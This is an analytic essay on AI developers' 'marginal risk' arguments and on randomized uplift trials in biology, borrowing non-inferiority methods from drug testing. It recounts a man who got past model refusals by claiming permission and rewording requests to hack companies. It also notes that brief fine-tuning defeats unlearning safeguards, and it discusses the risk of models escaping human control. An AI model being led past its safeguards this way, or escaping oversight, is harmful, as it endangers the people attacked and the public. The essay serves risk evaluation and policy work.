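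In the attack example, let *a* be the share of attackers who would use the rival's model if the developer's model refused to help. The others fall back on internet search, with which 10% complete the crucial step instead of 40%. If the developer's safeguards had been stopping everyone, removing them lets an extra

200 × (1 − a) × (0.40 − 0.10)

people complete it. If every attacker would have switched, the answer is zero and the argument holds. If 90% would have switched, six more people complete the step and, since one in 20 of them succeeds, there are 0.3 more attacks a year. If only half would have, removing the safeguards adds 1.5 attacks a year to the 2.5 that would have happened anyway.

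The argument also depends on two models being no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models can have complementary strengths. If attackers who used both models completed the step 45% of the time instead of 40%, there would be 4.5 attacks a year instead of four, even though everyone already had the rival's model.

A case Uren describes gives some support to both sides. A young man in Addis Ababa, apparently without much skill, used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past these refusals by rewording his requests. Uren says the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself.

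If safeguards stop an attacker this rarely, relaxing them would not have made much difference to him. But although he could now use Qwen, he might not have found it and switched if the closed models had refused. He also used two models, although this doesn't show he needed both.

### Accidents and loss of control

An attacker may look for the model with the weakest safeguards, but someone who gets dangerous medical advice was probably just using the chatbot they already had. The existence of a worse model elsewhere doesn't protect people from accidents like this.

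Suppose one company's chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year, or 100 people. If a second company with 100 million different users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, its chatbot will seriously harm another 100 people a year. The total would stay the same only if the second company's users would otherwise have used the first company's chatbot. Williams and colleagues make this point about bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and other harm to users' mental health.

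The argument does no better with loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping human control, and a second has an independent 1% chance, the risk from both is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

The second model adds almost as much risk as it would have posed on its own. It would add less if both models were likely to fail in the same circumstances, for example because their developers used similar training methods. It could add more if several escaped models exchanged code or made one another's behaviour worse, as Williams and colleagues warn they might.

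In the example of three developers racing to build superintelligence, each developer added only about 3 percentage points to the total risk, because the other two already made disaster very likely. So when the risks of losing control are independent, a developer can say that it adds much less risk than it would pose alone only when the total risk is already intolerable.

Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction between types of risk. It includes other companies' models and safeguards in its list of factors for judging the remaining risk from misuse, but not in the matching list for misalignment and automated AI research. However, it compares itself with others for both types of risk when deciding how well to protect a model's weights from theft.

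### Matching the safest system or the least safe one

GAMAB, the European transport principle, also compares new systems with existing ones, but does so to keep standards up. Its French name means "globally at least as good".

If three existing models of similar capability cause one, two and four units of harm a year, and the safest represents the state of the art, a rule like GAMAB would allow a fourth model to cause at most one unit. A developer relying on the argument from similar models would compare its model with the least safe one and could justify safeguards only slightly better than that model's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

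Some of Anthropic's commitments are closer to the transport rule. It promises to match its competitors if they all have strong safety measures, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. Commitments like these can spread good practice. Comparing with the weakest safeguards instead encourages the risk creep described earlier, and could also lower standards suddenly if one developer's lapse prompts the others to relax their safeguards at once.

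### Responsibility for a risk that others share

Some critics reject the argument on moral grounds, saying that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own. They compare AI developers to a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This would not be acceptable even if another laboratory were just as careless. They also object that the argument undermines cooperation. In their view, developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and if each considers only its own share of the risk, nobody is responsible for the total.

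The laboratory example is less of a problem for marginal reasoning than it seems. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the first still adds 0.99 percentage points of risk each month, so a correct marginal analysis would also show that it is unacceptable. In biosecurity research, people sometimes reason that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that this research is under strict regulatory oversight, which AI lacks.

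The moral objection is stronger when removing any single contributor would not prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its negligence made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines was enough to cause the cancer. Some courts would still hold every company liable. An AI company that recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none could also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

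Defenders reply that AI developers justify their work by saying they believe their participation improves the odds of a good outcome, not that it makes things only slightly worse. This is a better argument, but it depends on the same extra premise as Anthropic's collective-action case. The critics answer that they object to marginal risk as a policy norm, whatever any particular developer's motives.

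There is also a dispute about how large each developer's marginal risk is. If the total risk were split evenly among three to ten leading developers, each would account for between a tenth and a third of it, which would still be far too much when the risk is human extinction. Defenders reply that each developer's marginal risk is much smaller than that, as in the example of the three developers. The critics accept the correction, but it hardly helps the case for going ahead, because the smaller each developer's marginal risk looks, the easier it is for all of them to continue towards an outcome that none of them would choose.

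If a single project really carried such a high risk, its developer would have a selfish reason to stop. The main obstacle would then be getting assurance about other developers, since each might be willing to stop if it were confident that the others would too.

### Open-weight models

An existing open-weight model can provide the best evidence for this argument. A developer can download it and test it as thoroughly as its own models, and can assume that capable attackers can remove its safeguards. Nobody can withdraw it from circulation. If it is as capable as the developer's closed model, a thief would gain little by stealing the closed model's weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this comparison for protection against theft, according to Williams and colleagues, but whether the code allows it for other safeguards is less clear.

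Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and that governments should concentrate on improving cybersecurity. This is convincing for routine hacking, which open-weight models can already help with, but less so for abilities that only the leading closed models have. Even if open-weight models catch up within months, safeguards on the closed models give defenders those months to prepare.

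The argument is much riskier when used to justify releasing a model's weights. A company that offers a model through its own servers can restore the safeguards if it finds that it misjudged a rival, but it can't do so once it has released the weights.

A judgement that a new model adds little risk can be correct at release and wrong later. Suppose a rival's chatbot is poorly protected and available to everyone, and there are four attacks a year. A developer then releases an equally capable open-weight model. There are still four attacks a year, so the new model's marginal risk is zero. A year later the rival fixes its safeguards. Without the open-weight model, attackers would have only internet search, and there would be one attack a year. With it there are still four, so the release now adds three attacks a year, and the developer can't undo it. A closed model with weak safeguards is therefore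 a poor justification for an open release, unless there is good reason to think its safeguards will stay weak.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, accept part of this argument in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They consider a model's added risk minimal if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and they recommend only light testing for models well below the most capable closed models. But they would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could make it do with further training, rather than by how it behaves on release.

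They also recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Existing safeguards are fragile. Researchers have shown that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples can defeat leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. Switching can also become easier once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and republished it, because other people only need to download the result.

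Users can also accidentally weaken an open-weight model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and the original developer can't force anyone to install a fix. Concordia AI and Z.AI leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That is a reasonable description of the evidence, but a lack of substantial evidence doesn't show that the added risk is small, especially since nobody can count all the copies of an open-weight model or shut them down.

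A developer can release a model in stages before deciding whether to publish its weights. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights was still irreversible, but a staged release gives a developer time to check whether the models it is using for comparison are as capable, and as poorly protected, as it thought.

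## Uplift and how trials with people measure it

A developer that compares its model with a rival's usually has only test scores to go on. But the risk of misuse depends on what people manage to do with a model, which can differ a lot from what the model does alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results from experts without AI were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best help the models could give.

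### A causal effect on people

More precisely, uplift is the average effect of access to a model. Each person has two possible results: Y(1), how well they would do with the model, and Y(0), how well they would do without it. Over the population of interest,

uplift = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)].

A new model's higher benchmark scores may not mean more uplift, because people may fail to use the extra capability or may already be able to do that part of the task themselves.

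A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers have to compare different people with and without the model. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have done equally well under the same conditions. Suppose practised people complete a task 40% of the time and beginners 10%, with or without the model. If people choose whether to use it, and four in five of those who do are practised, compared with one in five of those who don't, the success rates will be 34% with the model and 16% without it. The apparent uplift of 18 percentage points comes entirely from who chose to use the model.

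If researchers assign people to the groups at random instead, access to the model has no systematic connection with practice or any other trait, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but these differences shrink as the groups grow, and the margin of error allows for them.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and all received four hours of training in using AI. They were then randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind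 and OpenAI (77 people). The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without that protection.

Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three tasks that formed the core sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

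Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates for the separate tasks:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
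| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome, which four of its 77 members achieved, compared with five of 76 in the other group. None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for keeping cells alive comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group kept cells alive, compared with 63% of the other group, a significant difference. But having AI might affect who keeps attending, so random assignment gives this comparison less protection against bias.

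The results for the intermediate steps favoured the AI group more clearly. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at keeping cells alive. However, the results for the 21 steps are not independent, because the same people go through the steps in order. If a few more people get started, completion rates can rise at every later step.

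### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If one more person had completed it with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, at 6.5% compared with 5.3%.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half. Percentage points are more informative here, and a standard approximate calculation puts the effect of AI between a 10-point decrease and a 7-point increase in the success rate.

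The trial makes the gain that many experts expected very unlikely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the respondents knew the results. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. The trial can't exclude that AI roughly doubles a small chance, which those forecasts also implied.

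Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Only 6.6% succeeded without AI. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. The trial would therefore probably have missed an increase of that size.

They later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate of the effect, but they chose the method after the trial, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the others. On the evidence so far, mid-2025 models gave novices a modest advantage at best in this setting.

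One explanation is that laboratory work needs hands-on skill, which is hard to get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back to the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had also asked for wrong materials, and only 29 made a last attempt with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%.

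The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% could overstate how well novices in general would do. Still, many participants failed at a step that requires only a computer, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and think a new trial could show more uplift. The forecasters expected less change. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

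The forecasters expected even a large uplift to raise the risk less than proportionally. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift. The median forecast for the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier laboratory study had pointed towards uplift, but the study was very small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five to use the internet alone. The task, getting bacteria to produce a protein, took about three days.

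On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI finished, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the participants achieved by themselves. With second attempts included, the paper gives totals of four out of five with AI and three out of five without it, but the successes it counts without AI add up to two.

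Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like this shouldn't aim for statistical significance at all. They argue that people vary too much and that closely observing how they use AI is worth more. Observation did reveal problems that a success rate would not. In early sessions, for example, instructions from a different version of ChatGPT kept referring to a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer can't use such observations to measure how much more a new model helps than the last one.

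They also recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any uplift stands out. But as the larger trial shows, such a task reveals little about uplift if almost nobody can finish it with AI either. It is hard to know beforehand which tasks people can finish with AI but rarely without it.

### AI against no AI

An internet-only group serves much the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. Comparing it with an AI group can show whether AI helps, but not whether the newest model helps more than its predecessor. In the larger trial, people in the AI group could choose among many models and switch between them, so the result doesn't measure any one model's contribution.

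The main exception is a trial that Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons wrote a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other researchers had already published. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

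This is the comparison a reader of a release announcement needs, but it is only weak evidence in favour of the new model. Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but only as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. With ten people in one group and twelve in the other, a few unusually good or bad biologists could account for much of the gap. In its account of the trial, Anthropic does not say whether participants were randomly assigned to the models. The best protocol written with each model had two critical failures.

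The same results show why comparing groups from separate trials can be misleading. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5, the model that Opus 4.6 replaced, averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. Everyone had 16 hours to do the work, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over only three. The difference in failures could be due to the model, the extra day or the people in each group.

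Anthropic did not report a group using an older model in its next trials. For Mythos 5, in June, it compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It also had five teams of three work on a biological attack scenario and reported no control group. In a separate exercise on crop disease, it paired biologists with specialists in using AI. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but no team tried it that way.

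Two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams of plant disease specialists in that exercise. When Anthropic ran a similar one with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists scored slightly higher. This is weak evidence that the newer model helps generalists less, because there were six biologists the first time and five the second, and one strong team could have reversed the order. To compare the two models directly, Anthropic relied on ratings from experts who had probed both.

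### Moving targets

Researchers have had decades to work out methods for drug trials, and a drug stays the same while they test it. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and repeatedly heard that AI models change during testing.

One interviewee planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests. The developer had updated it under the same name, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others, participants no longer all get the same treatment. In the 153-person trial, GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. A trial of a new model against its predecessor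 would be even more vulnerable, since an update to either could create or hide a difference. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee access to fixed versions throughout a study.

Control groups are hard to keep away from AI because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the experimental drug. If the true uplift is 20 points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses the same AI to full effect, the measured uplift will be only 15 points. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, including AI summaries in search engines. Four of the group's 76 members still said afterwards that they had occasionally used AI to help them study, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Some of the researchers interviewed suggest offering an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to breaking the rules.

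Participants' expectations can also affect the result, because they know whether they have AI. This would be easier to deal with in a trial of two models, because researchers could put both behind the same interface and hide their names.

People also differ in their skill with AI, and that skill changes with practice. One interviewee thought that someone who had never used AI would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. In the 153-person trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, even though the work involved judging by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive, so more use is not a reliable sign of more skill.

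A trial therefore measures a model together with its users' current ability to use it. Another interviewee complained that people confuse this with how well users would do a few years after release, once they had learnt more. That later performance often matters more for safety, and a short trial can't measure it.

### Trials and release schedules

A trial's result can be out of date by the time people read it. The 153-person trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. Four new leading models launched during the trial, according to one of the people who ran it, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, but developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

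The same post proposes large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. The post acknowledges that this works only for releases a developer can reverse, which excludes open weights, and only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

This seems the most realistic plan available, but it relies on benchmarks where they are weakest. Anthropic has released six models since May 2026, so most of its models would never be in a trial. For those models, Anthropic would have to use benchmarks to estimate how much uplift had changed since the last trial, and the existing trials suggest that changes in scores may not match changes in uplift.

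METR's post also argues that adding another model to a trial is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. If so, including the predecessor would add little to the cost, but the comparison would still be imprecise. Dividing 153 people into three groups leaves 51 in each, when groups of 76 and 77 were already too small, and detecting a difference between two models usually takes more people than detecting one between AI and no AI.

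Companies could learn a good deal about uplift in ordinary work without organising a trial. They often release products in phases, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests using a phased release as a natural experiment. If capacity or geography determines who gets the new model first, and the people still waiting use the old one, the difference between the two groups' results estimates what the new model adds. This method would suit office work or programming much better than weapons research.

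### Novices or experts

A common objection to these trials is that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new capability first. If regulators wait until novices show uplift, experts may have had dangerous help for some time. Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

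The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the chance. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. Novices would then pose the greater risk unless an expert's chance of success were more than 1,500 times a novice's.

That condition could easily hold even if novices have almost no chance of success. If one novice in 100,000 would succeed and one expert in ten, the expected numbers of successful attacks are 0.003 from novices and 0.02 from experts, so experts pose the greater risk. If AI then made novices ten times as likely to succeed without helping experts, the novices' figure would rise to 0.03 and they would pose the greater risk. Both groups need watching because the balance between them can shift as models improve. The assumption that experts are no more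 likely than novices to want to attack is also doubtful, since people with such intentions may seek out the training.

It isn't settled who gains most from a given model. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5, Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise drew more capability out of the model. These observations are compatible, because a novice might improve from 5 to 30 on some scale while an expert improves from 70 to 80. The novice would gain more, but the expert would still finish with the higher score.

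Experts are harder to study. According to METR's post, they are harder to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and work that could help an attacker needs closer oversight. Experts also vary more than beginners do. A recent PhD and someone who has run a virology laboratory for 20 years are both experts, and a small trial that happens to put more of the latter in one group could easily give a misleading result.

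One proposed solution is a crossover trial. Each expert does one task with the internet alone and a different but equally difficult task with AI, and a randomly chosen half of the group uses AI first. Each expert's result with AI is compared with their own result without it, so differences in general ability cancel out. If these differences account for 80% of the variation in results, a crossover trial with 12 people is as precise as an ordinary trial with 120.

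The saving depends on people carrying nothing over from one half to the other. Suppose an expert scores 50 without AI and 60 with it, and practice adds 5 to whichever task comes second. Experts who start with AI score 60 and then 55, a difference of 5. Those who start without it score 50 and then 65, a difference of 15. The average difference is 10, which is the true uplift, so ordinary practice doesn't bias the estimate.

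But people can also learn methods from the AI and still use them after they lose access to it. If that adds another 6 points to the second task for those who started with AI, they score 60 and then 61. The average difference falls to 7, so the trial understates the uplift. Drug researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body before giving the next one, but there is no equivalent for something a person has learnt. The trial also takes each participant twice as long, which gives developers more time to change the models, and researchers have to establish that the two tasks are equally hard.

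An alternative is to recruit about 100 experts with similar experience, such as two to five years of work after a PhD, and randomly assign them to groups. This avoids the carry-over problem, but it may be hard to find and pay that many experts.

A crossover could also compare a new model with its predecessor. The ratings by experts who tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 already resemble one, but these experts had presumably used the older model first. When they rated the newer model as equal or lower, it may have been partly because their expectations had risen. Anthropic could reduce this problem by randomizing the order and not telling the experts which model they were using.

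## Active comparators: what drug and device testing offers

Researchers can test a new drug against a placebo (a dummy treatment that looks the same) or against a drug that doctors already prescribe, which is called an active comparator. In an uplift trial, a predecessor model can serve as the active comparator.

The usual reason for choosing an active comparator is ethical. If an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, giving some patients a placebo instead is generally unacceptable, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), developed with European and Japanese regulators. Doctors and insurers also want these trials, because a comparison with a placebo doesn't show whether a new drug is better than the one already in use.

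The ethical reason hardly applies to uplift trials, since nobody suffers from attempting a harmless laboratory exercise with only a search engine. AI researchers can therefore compare a new model with its predecessor and with no AI in the same trial, which drug researchers often can't do.

### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

Let D be the success rate with the new model minus the success rate with the predecessor. A trial estimates D with a 95% confidence interval. The claim being tested determines where that interval must lie.

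| Claim about the new model | Type of test | Where the 95% interval for D must lie |
|---|---|---|
| It helps people more than the predecessor | Superiority | Entirely above 0 |
| It adds no meaningful risk | Non-inferiority | Entirely below +M |
| It helps people about as much as the predecessor | Equivalence | Entirely between −M and +M |

M is the margin, the largest difference that the researchers will treat as unimportant. They have to choose it before they see the results.

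In most drug trials, a non-inferiority test has to show that a new drug is not much less effective than an existing one. For misuse, where a higher score is worse, the test must instead show that the new model is not much more helpful than its predecessor. The closest medical equivalent is "non-inferior safety", which means showing that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect. The term appears in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which would replace two older European guidelines. The main American guidance, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), covers only effectiveness, though most of its statistical reasoning carries over.

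A "step change" claim is a superiority claim with a higher threshold, because the new model has to beat the existing trend as well as its predecessor. In the earlier example, the trend predicted 36% and the new model scored 40%. Even if the forecast were exact, a trial would need about 1,180 people using the new model to have an 80% chance of confirming a 4-point excess over the trend.

"No meaningful added risk" is a non-inferiority claim. The test assumes that the new model is worse by at least M, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. Developers often start instead by assuming no difference and report that they found no significant one, but smaller trials are more likely to miss a real difference. With 55 people per group and success rates of 40% and 30%, the interval for D runs from about −8 to +28 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but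 the trial hasn't ruled out an increase of 28 points.

In a very large trial, the new model can be statistically significantly riskier and still pass. If the interval for the increase in risk runs from 1 to 2.9 points and the margin is 3, the trial has shown that the risk went up, but by less than the margin. Readers therefore need the interval as well as the pass or fail result.

By this standard, some reassuring comparisons in system cards are incomplete. Anthropic's experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 as equal to or lower than that from Mythos 5, which is a non-inferiority comparison without a margin or a confidence limit. Their judgement is still evidence, but it does not show how large an increase they could have missed.

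### Choosing the margin

The FDA illustrates the choice of margin with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, which was compared with an older drug, streptokinase. Pooled placebo trials showed that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. If reteplase were 2.1 points worse than streptokinase, it might have no benefit, so 2.1 was the largest margin that could be used to show that it worked. The FDA calls this limit M₁. It then judged on clinical grounds that a new drug should keep at least half the benefit, which gave a stricter margin, M₂, of 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and the FDA approved reteplase.

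M₁ has no counterpart in a test of added risk. In the invented trial, the predecessor gives people 20 points of uplift over search, but that is no reason to tolerate 10 or 20 more. The margin has to come from a judgement about harm, as the European Medicines Agency recommends for safety comparisons. In the earlier attack example, 200 people try each year, and one in 20 of those who complete the crucial step succeeds in an attack. Each percentage point added to the completion rate for that step therefore adds 0.1 attacks a year. A 10-point margin allows up to one more attack a year on top of the predecessor's three, and a 3-point margin allows up to 0.3 more.

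The European Medicines Agency rejects choosing a margin just because an affordable trial can meet it. If no feasible trial can exclude an important difference, the agency wants researchers to admit that they can't demonstrate what they set out to. It also strongly discourages changing the margin afterwards, since it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence the change.

### How many people a trial needs

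The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups. In a superiority test, d is the true difference between them. In a non-inferiority test, d is the margin minus the true difference. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of succeeding if the assumed success rates are right.

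| What the trial should show | Assumed true success rates | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model beats search | 40% and 10% | 30 points | 29 |
| The new model beats the predecessor | 40% and 30% | 10 points | 354 |
| The new model exceeds the predecessor by less than 10 points | 30% and 30% | 10 points | 330 |
| The new model exceeds the predecessor by less than 3 points | 30% and 30% | 3 points | about 3,660 |

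The formula is rough for small groups, so 29 is optimistic. But because d is squared, finding a difference a third as large takes about nine times as many people.

The 3-point trial would need more than 7,300 people, about 48 times as many as the largest laboratory trial so far, assuming the new model is no more helpful than its predecessor. If the new model raised the success rate by 2 points, d would be only 1 point and each group would need about 33,600 people. If its safeguards cut the success rate to 25%, d would be 8 points and 490 people per group would be enough. A relatively small trial can therefore show that a release adds little risk only when the release lowers the risk by a fair amount.

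Stricter standards of evidence require even more participants. Uplift researchers have begun to write their own rules for trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the chance of a false positive to 0.5% for new causal claims, rather than the usual 5%. With that threshold, showing that the new model beats its predecessor would take about 600 people per group instead of 354.

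### Whether the trial could have found a difference

Two drugs will look alike in a trial if both work, or if neither works under the trial's conditions. A finding of non-inferiority is therefore evidence that the new drug works only if the trial has assay sensitivity, which is the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one.

Trials often fail to detect the effect of an effective drug. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no benefit, although the other trials all favoured aspirin. Only a small number of the more than 30 trials of beta blockers after a heart attack found a significant benefit. Even good trials for conditions such as depression and pain regularly fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, so the FDA warns that non-inferiority trials for these conditions may not be informative.

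Careless work in a trial usually makes the two groups look more alike, because patients skip doses, take other medicines or turn out not to have the disease. These problems make the sponsor's product less likely to succeed in a superiority trial, so the sponsor has a strong reason to prevent them, but they can help the product pass a non-inferiority trial.

Uplift trials have the same weakness. Suppose the new model raises the success rate from 30% to 40% among people who use it, but 40% of each group ignore their model and succeed only 10% of the time, as they would with search. The measured rates are then 22% and 28%, so the gain shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. A task that is too difficult, like the main sequence in the trial by Hong and colleagues, has a similar effect. A developer hoping to report no added risk has less reason to train participants well and choose a suitable task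 than one hoping to announce a large improvement.

Under the FDA's 2001 guidance, a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause it. If the side effect appears with that treatment but not with the new drug, the trial was evidently able to detect it. In AI trials, the predecessor can serve as the second treatment if earlier trials have shown that it gives uplift. Otherwise, researchers could give one group coaching from a specialist. If even the coached group did no better than people with search, a similar result for the new model would not be reassuring.

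The comparison also has to be fair. A trial favours a new drug if many of the patients have already failed to respond to the old one. Developers can make the same mistake by choosing tasks that the predecessor failed. The new model will then probably look better even if the two are equally capable overall, because some of the predecessor's failures were bad luck. Sponsors can also favour their own product through their choice of comparator or its dose.

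### The constancy assumption

A drug trial with no placebo group can't measure how well the comparator works. Researchers have to assume that it works as well as it did in earlier placebo trials. This constancy assumption can fail when standard treatment changes. ACE inhibitors repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Patients now also take newer drugs, and the FDA points out that nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would still have that effect when added to them.

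The equivalent assumption for AI is much harder to defend. Suppose a trial last year found 10% success with search and 30% with the predecessor, and a trial this year finds 30% with the predecessor and 40% with the new model. Adding the two gains gives 30 points of uplift over search, which is correct only if the success rate with search alone is still 10%. If better search engines have raised that rate to 20%, the new model's uplift over search is only 20 points. The second trial would not reveal the change, because the predecessor's score stayed the same.

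### A trial with three groups

Both problems are much easier to handle if the trial includes a group without AI. The European Medicines Agency considers trials that compare a new drug with both a placebo and an existing drug the best design scientifically, though they are often hard to justify ethically. In an AI trial of this kind, researchers randomly assign participants to use web search only, the predecessor or the new model, and each comparison between two groups answers a separate question.

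- Predecessor against search shows whether the trial can detect uplift and whether the predecessor still gives as much as it used to.
- New model against search shows how much the new model helps in total.
- New model against predecessor shows how much more the new model helps than the last one.

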